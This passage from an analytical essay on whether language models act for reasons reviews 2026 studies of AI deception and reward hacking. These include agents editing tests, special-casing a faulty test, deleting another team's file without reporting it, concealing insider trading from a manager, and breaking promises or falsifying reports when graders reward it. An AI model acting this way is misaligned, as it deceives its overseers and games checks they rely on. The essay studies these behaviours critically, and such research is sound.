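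In another version, the prompt told the models that their secret choice was number 8. They then assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent, so they could keep a secret choice when there was one. The models also gave reasons for whichever option the random draw had selected. When Shkolnikov had supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, they reported that reason.

This is a strong argument against trusting explanations that a model writes after it has answered, but a weaker one against trusting reasoning that comes before the answer, because that reasoning becomes part of what the model responds to. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting sentences into models' reasoning. One sentence told a model to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and another because he was human and the model hated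 humans. The insertions influenced what the models wrote, but the models did not admit it.

Shkolnikov also distinguishes what a model prefers from what it happens to say. He showed the models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. Because a model usually samples its answer, it can answer "No" even when it gives "Yes" a higher score. When the models' usual settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false. A single false statement is therefore poor evidence that a model preferred the false answer.

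A model may prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to deception. In Shkolnikov's third experiment, a trading agent acts on a secret tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, later asks for a report. A model might deny the tip to protect the agent's gains, or because it tends to answer "No" to such questions. The denial could mislead Amy only if she did not already know about the tip, so Shkolnikov varied whether she knew. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

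These averages combine differences that varied greatly with the wording of the question. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively phrased questions, and 8 points and 1 point with negatively phrased ones. Amy's ignorance made some difference to both models, but for Qwen almost only when the question was phrased positively.

Shkolnikov also told the agent to maximise its returns. This increased concealment even when concealment would have cost the agent its gains, though the increase was smaller than when concealment protected them. The result is exploratory, and his checks suggested that the models had not registered the payoffs properly. If the result holds up, the instruction worked partly as a cue, because profit-hungry traders in stories tend to hide things.

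Shkolnikov compares his approach to Davidson's distinction between a reason that would justify an action and the reason that caused it. But he also asks whether a deceptive aim originated in the model, and concludes that no existing experiment shows that it did. Acting for a reason doesn't require the aim to originate in the agent, since Nora can leave the bar for £20 even though the offer was her friend's idea.

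### Looking inside is not enough

Shkolnikov could read the models' preferences directly from their scores, which nobody can do with a person. Researchers also use probes to look inside models for states that resemble beliefs or desires. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that such evidence can't identify a mental state until researchers connect it with behaviour in many contexts.

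Their best example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. What a person accepts can vary with what is at stake, whereas beliefs change with the evidence and otherwise stay much the same across contexts.

Suppose a probe finds a state in the company's email model that tracks whether Priya's heater is dangerous. The model might believe the heater is dangerous, or it might only accept this, meaning that it treats the heater as dangerous when writing to customers. The probe could give the same reading either way, but an experimenter could tell the difference by changing the stakes and the evidence separately. If the model started treating the heater as safe because the company had complained about needless warnings, with no new information about the heater,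 it had probably only accepted that the heater was dangerous.

Friedman and Duede accept that internal evidence is useful but think that behaviour should come first. They borrow a comparison from neuroscientists, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. The feather's structure starts to make sense only once a scientist knows that birds fly.

This seems right about beliefs and desires, but behaviour is incomplete evidence too. A transcript in which a model misreports the equipment log looks the same whether the model preferred the false answer or a random draw produced it. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs either the scores or many repetitions. Behaviour across contexts also becomes less informative if a model can tell when researchers are watching, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

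### When behaviour follows the grade

In reward hacking, a model's behaviour follows the grade rather than the purpose of the task. The security company Gray Swan tests how often current models do this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, gives the tracker's figures as 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

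The tracker counts several kinds of misconduct as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This freed up the space, but in a way that nobody who needed the space would have wanted.

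Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, looked more closely at what models know when they cheat. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker required it to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agent to follow the specification, not to edit the tests, and that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one.

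| Model | Cheated, out of 120 attempts | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 of 120 |

In 97 per cent of the attempts that involved cheating, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, so ignorance does not explain the cheating. In about a third, it called its own approach a hack or cheating. Kimi K3 shows that an agent can cheat without hiding it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on these tasks but occasionally cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, so a low rate on one set of tasks does not guarantee a low rate on another.

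What the models said about shortcuts poorly predicted what they did. Before the programming tasks, Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 written dilemmas, half of which asked it to imagine having human impulses. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, and it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals in the human role, but it then cheated in 86 per cent of the programming tasks. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest the same. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models all took banned shortcuts in the institute's cybersecurity tests, and that when testers asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

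However, the programming instructions were ambiguous. Passing every test was the only condition for acceptance, so an agent could have reasoned that the user cared more about the tests than the specification. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling the agent to give the specification priority, leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict, no model cheated in 280 further attempts. This suggests that the original cheating was more a bad guess about what the user wanted than indifference to it. But a bad guess would not explain why so many agents left the conflict out of their reports, or why some edited the tests after being explicitly told not to.

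### Pressure that works as a cue

Ozer and Nti expected pressure to make the models cheat more and a warning about a human auditor to make them cheat less. Both effects went in the expected direction, but neither survived the correction for multiple tests. They also measured how pressure affected the models' patience, using a questionnaire that offers 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The usual formula for people's answers is

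V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after D days, and k measures impatience. Someone who is indifferent between $11 today and $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25, which is extremely high. The models started out patient, with typical values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006.

When a new conversation began with a sentence telling the model it was under pressure, k was 2.8 times as high. When the same sentence came after a first round of answers, k was 12.6 times as high. For a model that started with a k of 0.001, $55 in 117 days would be worth about $49 today. The first increase would reduce this to about $41 and the second to about $22.

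If pressure itself made the models impatient, the same sentence should have had a similar effect in both places. Ozer and Nti think a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer and uses the sentence about pressure to choose which way to change. An experimenter who used only the second method could have mistaken this for a loss of self-control.

### The grade as a reason

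A model can exploit a grading scheme without considering the grade. For example, it might have learned to insert a line that skips any difficult test only because training rewarded programs with that line, in which case the difficult test would be a cue. But when GPT-5.6 Sol considered writing a special case into its program, a summary of its reasoning included the words "I wonder if the grader would catch it", which looks more like weighing a consideration than responding to a cue.

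Whether the grade is a normative reason depends on the theory. On a desire-based theory, it is one if the model wants a good grade. On a value-based theory, it probably isn't one when the work fails its purpose, because the grade then has no value. On either theory, the grade can be the model's motivating reason. The model would then be like the man who rescues a child for the praise, except that he normally has to rescue the child to be praised, while a bad program can get a good grade if the test is faulty.

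Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test for this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

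grader gap = rate(grader for, developer against) − rate(grader against, developer for)

where each rate is how often the copy uses list comprehensions. If the first copy used them 90 per cent of the time and the second 57 per cent, the gap would be 33 points.

The articles had to include the developer's opposing preference because, if they had said only that graders like list comprehensions, a model might have inferred that users like them too, and used them to be helpful. Højmark and colleagues also checked the measure on a model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. In an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the model's sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little.

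Such a model responds to its beliefs about the grader much as Nora would respond to learning that the £20 note was a forgery, but it responds to the wrong reason. The measure does not show whether the model values a good grade for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Cues and grades can be hard to separate in groups of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, showed agents a teammate's cheat and changed only whether it was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly all agents copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, which fits the pursuit of a grade. But most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected, although agents working alone rarely cheated. An agent pursuing only acceptance should have avoided a method that had just failed, so the example itself seems to have acted partly as a cue.

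### Changing the reason and keeping the cue

The same approach can test whether a model acts on the reason it states. When the company's model tells Priya to unplug her heater because sparks can start a fire, it may be responding to the danger or to the word "sparks". The two usually appear together in ordinary emails, but an experimenter can separate them by writing emails that contain both, either one alone, or neither. The table gives invented rates at which two models advise the customer to unplug the heater.

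| What the email says | Danger | "Sparks" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heater gives off sparks | Yes | Yes | 96% | 97% |
| The plug has turned brown and smells of burning | Yes | No | 14% | 91% |
| The heater's colour sparks arguments at home | No | Yes | 88% | 7% |
| The heater arrived in the wrong colour | No | No | 4% | 3% |

The models would seem equally good if we tested them only on the first and last emails. We measure the effect of the danger by comparing emails that differ only in whether there is danger. For Model A, the danger adds 8 points when the email contains the word and 10 when it doesn't, an average of 9. For Model B, the average is 89. The word adds an average of 83 points for Model A and 5 for Model B. Both models would give the same explanation in Priya's case, but only Model B's would be roughly true.

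Model A might still understand the danger. If it says, when asked, that a brown plug is a fire risk, then it can recognise the reason but doesn't act on it when answering emails. That would be a failure of reactivity, at least if we trust an answer it gives only when asked.

Model B might be responding to another cue, such as the word "burning". To rule this out, the experimenter would need many descriptions of danger that share no words, and some harmless emails that use alarming words, such as one about a heater used as a prop in a play about a house fire. Model B might also warn customers only because it believes that graders like warnings. To check this, the experimenter could use Højmark and colleagues' method to train a copy that believes graders penalise warnings. If that copy still warned about the brown plug 90 per cent of the time, the danger would be the better explanation. If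 the rate fell to 20 per cent, Model B would mostly have been pursuing the grade.

### Promises and other moral considerations

Moral reasons should be tested in the same way, because Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise them in an understandable pattern. Suppose the company's model has promised Priya that it will chase her refund on Friday. If she writes to say that she has the money and the model needn't bother, a model that responds to moral reasons should drop the task. It should still keep its promise if the change is morally irrelevant, such as giving her a different name or having her write in capital letters. A model that kept promises to Priya but not to Peter would resemble Edwina, who helps a man if he is wearing a Yankees cap.

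Højmark and colleagues' honesty tests come close to this. In one, a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One copy of the model believed that graders reward finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other believed the reverse. These beliefs made little difference to whether the model behaved honestly early in o3's reinforcement learning, but they made a large difference later. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

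The promise was the same for both copies, so the change in behaviour came from the beliefs about who wanted what. This suggests that the later version treated its promise as a much weaker reason than the grade, but it does not show that the promise had no influence. To test that, the experimenter would have to keep the beliefs about the grader fixed and have the supervisor release the model from its promise.

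### Training to the test

Developers who know that researchers will use tests like these can train models to pass them. A model could then produce the results in Model B's column of the table, or ignore customers' names when keeping promises, without any general capacity to respond to reasons.

The model might have memorised the right answers. Gray Swan guards against this by keeping its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Testing a model on new descriptions of danger or new kinds of promise should also show whether it has only memorised old ones.

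Private items are less useful against a model that has learned to please graders in general. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a model that might learn "the grader wants alignment and I want to please the grader". It would behave well on unseen items as long as it could work out what the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues share the concern that training against bad behaviour may change what a model believes graders reward but not what it cares about. To detect such a model, researchers would have to change its beliefs about the grader, or observe it where nothing suggests that anyone is grading. Observation would miss a model that believed it was always being graded, but changing its beliefs about the grader could still reveal it.

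If a model passes all these checks, with new items and altered beliefs about graders, the objection is much weaker. Training produced the model's behaviour, but parents also train children to keep promises, often with praise. We don't conclude that an adult can't act on a promise because praise once helped her learn to. We want to know whether she keeps her promises when praise is unlikely, and whether she sees that a promise no longer binds her once the other person releases her from it.

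On the teleological view, a person's reasons depend on what she would do if things were different, so a model with the right pattern of behaviour in every such case would meet all the requirements for acting for reasons. Davidson and Schlosser would also ask what causes the pattern. Evidence from inside the model could help answer that question, because the model's behaviour would already have shown researchers what to look for. If they could alter the state that represents the heater as dangerous, and the model then stopped giving the warning and its explanation, they would have some evidence that the explanation was true.
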